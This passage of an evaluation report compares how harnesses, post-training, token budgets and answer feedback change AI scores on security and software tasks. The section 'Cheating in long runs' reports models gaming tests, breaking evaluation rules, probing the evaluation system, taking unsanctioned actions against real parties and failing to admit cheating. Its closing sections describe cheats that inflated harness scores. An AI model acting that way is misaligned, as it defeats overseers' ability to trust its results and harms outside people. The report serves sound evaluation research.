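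The gain may be real even though it is not statistically significant. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about zero to 16 points, and 16 points is more than half the starting score. The interval is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. The study is good evidence against a harness gain as large as the 26 points from training, but fairly weak evidence against a gain of 10 or 12 points.

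METR's result also depends on its choice of baseline harness. It tested two public harnesses with the same model, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built on the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than its basic harness. The ReAct agent performed very poorly until METR improved its handling of long outputs and stalled commands, and even then it did worse than the basic harness. Had METR used either public harness as its baseline, it would have reported a larger harness gain. InterCode's loop, which had a short memory, was a similarly weak baseline. Much of Palisade's and CTFAgent's gains may have come from fixing defects that METR's basic harness never had.

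### Post-training as a third factor

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which produces the base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on instructions, human ratings or tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows requests and uses tools. Post-training changes the weights, so the GPT-4 base model and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 are different models that share the same pretraining.

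A comparison that divides progress into "model" and "harness" counts post-training as part of the model. That is reasonable for someone who can only use the finished model, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how much unused ability an old model had, because the 26 points came from post-training an existing network. Anyone with the base weights could in principle have done similar work. For this reason, METR (2024) advises evaluators to measure what a model can do after plausible enhancement, including fine-tuning. In security, for example, Zhuo and colleagues trained open models on hacking transcripts.

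Post-training may only draw out abilities that the base model already had, or it may also teach new ones. Learning to write a command in the right format looks like drawing out an existing ability, while long training on thousands of programming tasks looks more like teaching new ones. Test scores can't separate the two effects.

METR's design also leaves the interaction between post-training and the harness unknown. A full experiment with three factors (pretraining, post-training and harness) at two levels each has eight combinations, and METR ran five. It never put the base model into the most advanced harness, so the 26- and 8-point gains apply only to adding post-training before that harness. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, which included an example of how an agent behaves. It thinks more work would probably have raised the base model's 5% score and reduced the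 apparent gain from post-training.

METR included some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task, which may exaggerate the differences between agents at about that level. Other limits may have made the estimates too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It expected "substantial headroom to remain".

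### Claude Code and Codex against simpler harnesses

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into harnesses than METR could. Their programming products, Claude Code and Codex, use harnesses that each company has optimised for its own models. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested whether these products would raise the time horizons that METR publishes. Jurkovic published the comparison in METR's *Notes*, a series for rough updates.

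METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. Jurkovic compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (95% interval 170–729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117–480), presumably from the ReAct and Triframe runs.

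Jurkovic estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data many times and recalculating the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes time horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Both problems matter less for a comparison of harnesses than for a single time horizon, because the model and the tasks stay the same. Even so, a gain of 20% or 30% from a better harness could easily have gone unnoticed.

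Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million in every harness, which raised the concern that the commercial harnesses needed more. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so Jurkovic repeated that measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest a different explanation. People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and can correct their mistakes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which allowed a limited number of queries, it repeatedly used up most of them in a script that did not print the answers.

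Jurkovic thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. GPT-5-Codex might also be much better suited to Codex than GPT-5 is, although Jurkovic doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, makes such a large advantage less likely. METR estimated that model's time horizon at under an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness. The tasks were not identical, but METR still expected Codex to do significantly worse in a direct comparison. A simple harness with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, although OpenAI attributes much of the same model's improvement on CTFs to working across several context windows.

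METR's harnesses were also a strong baseline. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators choose each model's harness using a small set of practice tasks and fix spurious failures before the main test. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with the harness that seemed better for its model.

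A newer harness can be slightly worse for an older model. When METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models in both on the same tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower in Inspect. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. The other three, all Claude models, showed no significant difference. On the enlarged set of tasks, the gap nearly disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR did not re-run GPT-3.5 or its predecessors, partly because the tool-calling harness would have needed significant changes.

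A result from outside security shows how much the choice of baseline matters. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The benchmark's creators normally ran all models in one harness, CORE-Agent. In *CORE-Bench is solved*, whose full title adds "using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code", they report what happened when they switched. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores, before corrections to the grading:

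| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from the same harness that did not improve its results on METR's tasks, while the older Opus 4.1 lost almost 10. Anyone who tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer one was worse. The creators suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The second explanation would also fit METR's result, since ReAct gives the model few instructions that could hinder it.

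### Could older models match current ones?

METR's 2024 result became evidence in a 2025 debate on the forum LessWrong. Gabriel Alfour argued that AI models have an "overhang" of abilities that nobody has drawn out, because companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one. Researchers have put far more effort into the newest models than into old ones such as GPT-3 or Llama 2. If Alfour is right, safety rules triggered when a model reaches a certain measured ability could take effect much too late.

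One sceptic asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could perform at today's level with the best possible elicitation. The sceptics doubted it. In one participant's experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because they did not understand the problem, and a harness could do little to fix that. A prompt with detailed instructions for one task might help, but then a human has done part of the work. Another participant pointed out that METR had worked hard to raise scores on its own tasks and had beaten the public harnesses it tried, but had gained much less than OpenAI did from post-training. On this view, it was better to wait six months for a developer's next round of post-training than to build a harness.

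Alfour replied that METR's business is not building coding agents, and cited products such as Claude Code as a sign that specialist work on them matters. This would mean that METR's returns were low because non-specialists had made only a small effort. Others in the debate thought the tasks were too narrow. Developers already train their models heavily on programming, so a better harness may add little on those tasks. They have done much less to train models to run a simulated shop or operate a graphical browser.

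The February 2026 comparison weakens Alfour's objection about effort, since Anthropic and OpenAI have strong incentives to build good harnesses. The CORE-Bench result supports Alfour, because the standard harness elicited only slightly more than half of what Opus 4.5 could do. Neither result settles the general question, because CORE-Bench is a single benchmark and a harness that fails to raise a score shows only that one attempt failed.

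Much of the disagreement is about whether post-training counts as elicitation. Alfour listed fine-tuning among the ways to draw out unused ability. The sceptics treated a developer's post-training as progress in models, and took its large effect as a reason to think that elicitation has little to offer. METR's figures are consistent with both positions, because the GPT-4 base model had much to gain from post-training but the June 2023 version had little to gain from prompts, tools and extra inference. One of the sceptics accepted that reasoning models had revealed unused ability that post-training could draw out. An ordinary re-run of a closed model tests only the effect of prompts, tools and extra inference, because outsiders cannot repeat the developer's post-training.

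### How far the results carry over to security

The 2024 study contains almost no evidence about security. Only 6 of each agent's 249 attempts were on the two security tasks, and succeeding on all six instead of none would have raised an agent's total by 2.4 points. Neither task needed a remote machine, so EnIGMA's tools for exchanging messages with a server would not have helped. Another 35% of the weight was on science questions and numerical estimates, for which a debugger is useless.

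METR's rules also allowed agents only one answer, with no feedback on it, so METR could not use published harnesses that try again after a failure. Retrying suits many security tasks because an attacker can often see whether an exploit worked. Naptime's gain on memory corruption depended largely on repeated, automatically checked attempts. *METR Updates & Research Directions* also reports that splitting eight hours of GPU time into separate 30-minute attempts and keeping the best result improved performance a lot, and that this helped the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than the older one.

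The 2026 comparison is more relevant. HCAST, which supplies 157 of METR's 228 tasks, includes cybersecurity tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that most HCAST tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are CTFs or machine learning problems. Tasks of about this length strongly influence GPT-5's time horizon, so a large benefit from Codex on CTFs would probably have shown up unless losses on other tasks cancelled it out. But Claude Code and Codex are built for programming, so the comparison does not test a harness designed for hacking, such as Naptime or EnIGMA, against a plain loop.

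The sceptics' argument from post-training is probably strongest for CTFs and recent models. CTFs are convenient for training because a program can check the flag, and a model that has practised on them needs less help from its harness. GPT-4 presumably had little such practice in 2023, which may be another reason why security harnesses helped its generation so much. The argument is weaker for finding unknown flaws in large programs, where success is harder to check and developers have fewer exercises to train on. METR made a similar point in 2024, warning that dangerous abilities might be less similar to those OpenAI had already optimised, which would leave more room for easy gains.

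Token budgets may also matter more in security. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. But according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute expects that lifting the 2.5-million-token cap on its security tasks would push success rates too high to estimate time horizons reliably.

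## The AI Security Institute's runs of older and newer models with larger budgets

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much a run's budget affects scores on security tasks. AISI normally calculates its time horizons for capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges using a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that both choices lead it to underestimate what models can do, but it keeps them so that it can compare models.

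By contrast, one of Irregular's trends combines the effects of changes in models and harnesses. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the firm's hardest private challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and harnesses.

### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

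In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study in which each ran a subset of its private tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both groups of models gained from the larger budgets, and that the newer ones gained more. Recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

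AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 to 10 million tokens is two doublings, and going from 10 to 50 million is another 2.3. If the pattern holds across that range, a tester who stops at 10 million misses more than half of the gain between 2.5 and 50 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens.

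AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, although a few approached $100. At $10 per attempt, running one model five times on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Most institutions could therefore afford to re-run an older model that is still available.

However, a larger budget can raise the cost of each success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one challenge with a limit of 1,000 turns, a leading model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at an average cost of $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. The successful attempts cost only $7.15 on average, so most of the money went on failed attempts that kept running. If every success had come within the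 first $10 of spending, stopping each attempt there would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less. Long runs help show whether a model can solve a task at all, but someone who needs only one success may do better with many shorter runs.

AISI says it cannot precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. It thinks the ability to use a long run depends on the model, because models in the same type of harness gained different amounts. This is reasonable evidence that the effect of a larger budget depends on the model. The study did not compare harness designs, so it doesn't show how much a different harness would have added at the same budget. AISI also cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

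The result contrasts with METR's finding that a larger budget barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon. AISI notes the discrepancy and leaves open whether its finding extends beyond security.

### Why the budget and compaction go together

A larger token budget is a change to the harness, and on long tasks it often helps only if the harness also compacts the record. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model processes the whole record at every step, a run uses about 10 million tokens in 100 steps, and the record then fills a context window of 200,000 tokens. Without compaction, the run would have to end there or start dropping old material, even with a budget of 50 million tokens.

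With compaction, which AISI's later experiments triggered once the record passed 130,000 tokens, the run can continue. If the summary takes up 10,000 tokens, a run of 50 million tokens has room for about 700 steps and 11 compactions. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the record would have reached only about 100,000 tokens, so compaction would never have started. Without compaction, much of the extra budget would have been hard to use. These step and summary sizes are invented, but they show why the gain can't be divided between budget and compaction when a study raises one and adds the other at the same time.

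It is less clear how much a model benefits from continuing a long run instead of starting again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions by how they rank against others on the same task, and finds that after the first few compactions, agents improve no faster than repeated independent attempts. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones. None of the paper's results are about hacking, but AISI's gains do not prove that its agents were building on their earlier work, since repeated fresh attempts can also produce steady gains.

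Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (summer 2026) took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared its token use with the time a skilled human would need. The tokens required rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If tokens were the only limit, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million should bring tasks at least 20 times as long within reach. One recent model's 80% time horizon on the CTFs rose only about sixfold, from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, so the model's ability and reliability probably mattered too.

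### Ten models on 71 tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of older and newer models. Its security data cover ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), on AISI's 71 CTFs. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI had collected these results earlier, under a protocol nearly identical to the one McFadyen and colleagues used for their other benchmarks. That protocol combined a simple ReAct loop, compaction and repeated submissions.

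One set of long runs gives a score for every smaller budget as well. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each successful run had used when it reached its solution. The score at a budget of t tokens is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point:

S(t) = (number of runs solved within t tokens) / (number of all runs)

This gives each model's scores at a range of budgets, whereas a two-by-two table would give only two scores per model. The scores at small budgets may differ slightly from those of a run capped at that budget, because a model told it has few tokens might work differently.

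McFadyen and colleagues then split the progress between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five attempts. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve the tasks it can reach. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks. They estimated how each part changed with release date, on a scale where o3 is 0 and Mythos Preview is 1. Each coefficient is therefore the change over the year between those two releases, for a task of average difficulty.

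| Measure | Coefficient | Meaning over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | The chance that a model can reach a given task rises by about 49 percentage points |
| Efficiency | −0.599 | Successful attempts need about a quarter as many output tokens |
| Reliability | +0.218 | Attempts on tasks within reach succeed about 22 percentage points more often |

The efficiency figure is on a logarithmic scale, so −0.599 is a factor of 10^−0.599, or about 0.25. All three figures come from a straight line fitted to the ten models, not from comparing o3 with Mythos Preview directly. The paper reports all three as highly significant, but its standard errors for reach and reliability account only for variation between tasks. With ten models from two developers, a different choice of models could change the estimates considerably.

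The gain in reach was larger on harder tasks. The estimated gain is about 64 points for a task that the other models solved 20 percentage points less often than average, and about 34 points for one that they solved 20 percentage points more often than average. Newer models also gained more reliability on harder tasks.

Measured reach partly depends on reliability. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, compared with 81% for a model that solves it in half of attempts. Some of the measured gain in reach could therefore come from models becoming more consistent on tasks they could already sometimes solve. In a re-run, allowing more attempts might show that the older model can solve some tasks that appear beyond its reach.

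The efficiency estimate has a different problem, since each model is measured on the tasks it can solve. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve. The coefficient shrank to −0.396, meaning the newest models needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. The reduction was apparently larger on harder tasks. The paper's equation also implies this, although the written explanation in its appendix gives the opposite interpretation.

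Newer models do better on average, but AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Re-running an older model on a small selection of tasks could therefore easily overstate or understate the gap between it and newer models.

### Still improving at the cap

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the paper's threshold for this is low. McFadyen and colleagues measured each model's gain over the last doubling, from 25 to 50 million tokens, and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a model as still improving if the rate was at least 1 percentage point, which is a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes are enough to meet the threshold, so a model could meet it and have very little left to gain.

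The differences between models are stronger evidence. In nearly every pair of models, the newer one scored higher at 50 million tokens and gained more percentage points from each tenfold increase in budget once it had begun to solve tasks. A ceiling on the scores would have limited the newer models' gains more, so their larger gains are probably real, at least when measured in percentage points.

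In terms of the two-by-two table, o3 gains less from the larger budget than Mythos Preview does. But the oldest model here was only a year older than the newest, and o3 was already a reasoning model trained to use tools, so we can infer little about GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo from these results. In the CTF results that AISI published with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4 had only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI states there that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of them. The claim about models before April 2025 presumably rests on runs with the smaller cap. AISI has also said that many earlier models quickly stopped improving, so a larger budget might not have changed the result.

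The pattern may weaken as the tasks become too easy for newer models. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest CTFs on every attempt with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A budget of 50 million tokens could not raise Mythos Preview's score on those six tasks, but it might still raise an older model's.

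The other benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' study suggest that the benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the kind of task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens raised scores by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, in much the same harness as the CTFs. The kind of task could therefore explain METR's finding that a larger budget barely helped on mainly software tasks, without any effect from the harness.

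### Fair to every model, best for none

A shared protocol gives every model the same loop, instructions, budget and number of attempts. If two models then score differently, the difference did not come from giving one of them better tools or more time. The harness may still suit some models better than others.

Compaction, for example, starts at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. A model with a larger window therefore loses detail earlier than it needs to. Each model also has to write its own summary and continue from it, which some newer models have practised in training. An older model might do better if the harness kept the full text of its most important findings, but giving the feature only to that model would make the comparison unequal.

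The way the protocol spends its tokens may also favour newer models. On their five benchmarks outside security, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the average success rate was 65.7% with one long attempt and 72.0% with ten shorter ones. The shorter attempts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 did worse with them on TerminalBench. They did not run this comparison on the CTFs. If the same holds there, splitting the 50 million tokens into several attempts would help o3 more than Mythos Preview and narrow the gap between them.

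McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what models can achieve with larger budgets. This bound applies to each model's score but not necessarily to the differences between models, because better elicitation could help the older model more. AISI's simple harness probably has few defects of the kind that held models back on InterCode-CTF, but nobody has tuned it separately for each model in the comparison.

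### What feedback on a flag adds

In the security runs, the harness reported whether the model had solved the task. A model that submitted a wrong flag could therefore keep working, whereas without this feedback it might have stopped after misjudging its answer as correct. The feedback did not indicate partial progress or what was wrong.

This feedback is an important part of the elicitation, but its effect on the CTFs is unknown because AISI ran them only with feedback. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect on their other benchmarks by replacing the verdict with a neutral message that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On TerminalBench, which is closer to a CTF, they added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, and the effect of feedback on eventual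 success was not statistically significant. Models needed fewer submissions with feedback, reaching 90% of the total gain by the fifth submission, compared with the fourteenth without it.

Feedback on submitted answers is more realistic for security tasks than for exam questions, because attackers can often tell whether an exploit has worked. Flags are also long and specific enough that a model is unlikely to guess one, even with repeated attempts. But feedback makes the results harder to compare with tests that allow a single unverified answer, as METR's did in 2024. A re-run that adds both feedback and a larger budget should report the feedback as a separate change to the harness.

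### Attack scenarios of 32 and 7 steps

A CTF usually tests one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent has to carry out a longer attack, with each stage depending on earlier ones. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Counting completed steps shows progress even when no model finishes.

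On the corporate network, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. Opus 4.6, the newest model with an available average at that budget, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's runs of up to 100 million tokens, so its gain was at or near that maximum.

| Model | Average steps of 32, 10 million tokens | Average steps of 32, up to 100 million tokens |
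|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | 16 |

AISI capped its runs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 million tokens, so without a re-run it is unknown what either would have gained from the larger budget. Even a 59% gain would have taken GPT-4o to only 2.7 steps. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed 8.1 more steps than GPT-4o, and the larger budget raised Opus 4.6's result by another 6.2.

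The oldest model that AISI ran with up to 100 million tokens was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress levelled off within that budget, and suggest that it had reached the limit of its ability. Folkerts and colleagues had reported no overall plateau in performance as budgets increased. These findings are compatible, because the trend across several models can keep rising after one of them levels off. For some models, the curves above 10 million tokens are also based on fewer runs. Sonnet 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and 5 beyond that.

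The best single run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so these times are rough. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. According to AISI, no model has finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

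Larger budgets helped less on the industrial range. The most recent of the seven models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and the best run completed 3. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish this range either, but AISI reports that the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate attack in 6 of 10.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the agent. That probably makes large budgets look more useful than they would be against a monitored network, where hundreds of extra steps would give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

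### Cheating in long runs

A model can also obtain a flag without doing what the task was designed to test. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported attempts to cheat in all of AISI's capability evaluations and analysed the security tests in detail. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

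AISI used another language model to search the records of the runs for such behaviour. It found cases in every model it tested, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The monitoring model can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

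These rates count attempts to cheat, but the main concern for scores is attempts that succeed and go unnoticed. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of them includes a successful cheat. So the scores from its large-budget runs are probably not badly inflated.

Longer runs give a model more opportunities to cheat. For illustration, if a model had a 0.5% chance of trying to cheat in every 2.5 million tokens, it would do so in about 10% of 50-million-token runs. AISI does not report how the rate changes with the length of a run. Late successes also deserve more suspicion because the model has usually tried the more obvious approaches by then. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way around the problem. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try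 to get into AISI's evaluation system, which triggered a security alert.

Checking could sensibly start with the 8% of tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens. If that share refers to the full set of 71 CTFs, it is about six tasks, few enough for a person to read every successful transcript. Asking the models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. Models did not consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

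Testers also have to decide how to score a run once they find cheating. Counting it as a failure may be too strict, since the model might have solved the task properly with its remaining tokens. Leaving it out can bias the result, because models may cheat more often on tasks they cannot otherwise solve. Repeating the run with the shortcut blocked would be better, but testers would then have to treat the older models the same way to keep the results comparable.

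Blocking shortcuts can make tests less realistic. A week after the cheating report, AISI detected data leaving one of its test systems during an evaluation in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations. If these changes limit what agents can reach online, they also change the harness, and AISI will need to re-run some earlier models under the new conditions to make scores from before and after comparable.

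## The same models in several harnesses on Cybench and CyberGym

AISI ran every model in the same simple loop, so we can't tell from its results whether a different harness would have helped all of them equally. Other researchers have tested the same models in several harnesses. The choice of harness barely mattered on some tests, but changed a model's score by more than 40 percentage points on others.

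### Two models in four harnesses on Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues first ran eight models in a harness called structured bash, with one attempt of up to 15 steps per task. Before each command, the model had to write a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought and a log of its progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks, GPT-4o five, and Llama 3 70B came last with two. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

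Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then got three attempts per task in each of four harnesses. The action-only version drops the written reasoning. The terminal version keeps a session open so the agent can operate interactive programs, much as EnIGMA does. The fourth adds web search. In separate runs, the agent also had to answer a series of smaller questions about each task, such as which file contains the flaw, so it could earn credit for partial progress.

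| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tasks solved of 40 | GPT-4o, tasks solved of 40 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, smaller questions | GPT-4o, smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 | 7 | 51% | 40% |
| Action-only | 6 | 5 | 50% | 44% |
| Terminal | 8 | 4 | 49% | 27% |
| Web search | 8 | 6 | 50% | 42% |

Compared with structured bash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task with the terminal and one more with web search, while GPT-4o solved three fewer with the terminal and one fewer with web search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of a harness depends on the model. They suggest that the extra tools give a model more options but also complicate the task, so the model gains only if it uses them well.

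The counts are too small to support firm conclusions. For the terminal, the interaction (the part of the gain specific to one pairing of model and harness) is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points if the four scores are independent. In structured bash, GPT-4o's score rose by two tasks just from having three attempts instead of one.

The smaller questions are better evidence because each task has several. The terminal cut GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 40% to 27% and hardly changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so it probably did hurt GPT-4o. With web search, GPT-4o answered slightly more questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly fewer. This reverses the pattern on whole tasks, so the apparent interaction there may well be noise.

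All four harnesses also showed the model only its last three steps and capped its input at 6,000 tokens. InterCode's loop had a similarly short memory, and removing that limit was one of the first changes Palisade made. The Cybench comparison therefore covers four versions of one restrictive design and doesn't show what either model would have gained from looser limits.

### One model in five harnesses

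In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran alias2-mini, a mid-range model from their own company, Alias Robotics, in different harnesses on 33 of the Cybench tasks. They chose a mid-range model partly because a frontier model would have solved too many tasks for differences between harnesses to show. *CT0* (2026) reports that the strongest models now solve more than 80% of these 33 tasks within three attempts, and AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solves all of Cybench on the first attempt.

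| Harness for alias2-mini | Solved of 33 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Codex | 15 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 |
| GCAI (Alias Robotics) | 10 |
| CAI (Alias Robotics) | 7 |
| At least one of the four harnesses other than Mistral Vibe | 17 |
| The same four in parallel, without sharing | 17 |
| The same four in parallel, with shared notes | 19 |

The range from 7 to 15 shows that the choice of harness can double a fixed model's score. Some of the difference comes from the budget, because CAI stops after $10 or 100 turns and the other harnesses were allowed more. The two best harnesses were general programming products, and they beat both harnesses that Alias Robotics had built for security work.

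Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude instead that the best harness is a combination of several. Together, four harnesses solved two more tasks than the best single one, and Mistral Vibe added an eighteenth. But using four harnesses also means making four attempts at every task. The same model solved 16 tasks in earlier tests with three attempts, under somewhat different limits on time and spending. Four attempts in Claude Code alone might have done as well as one attempt in each of four harnesses, but the study did not compare the two.

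The evidence for sharing notes is even weaker. Compared with the parallel run without sharing, the paper lists five newly solved challenges and one lost, which would make the total 21, not the reported 19. CAI solved three of the five without reading or writing any notes, so those three were most likely luck. Codex solved a fourth, a cryptography challenge called failproof. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested other models on 23 Cybench tasks and found that on five of them, including failproof, every success in the baseline runs came from cheating. Alias Robotics had taken steps to block cheating, but someone would still need to read the transcript closely before crediting Codex's success to shared notes.

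Those steps also seem to have changed the ranking of the harnesses. An appendix to the paper still gives a second set of results, in which Codex solved 20 tasks, CAI 19, Claude Code 18 and GCAI 17. The captions of the main results mention a fix to the anti-cheating measures, so these higher numbers presumably come from runs before the fix. If so, CAI fell from second place to last when the shortcuts were blocked, which would mean that a harness can score well because it lets the agent find stored answers.

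### Ten models on 200 challenges

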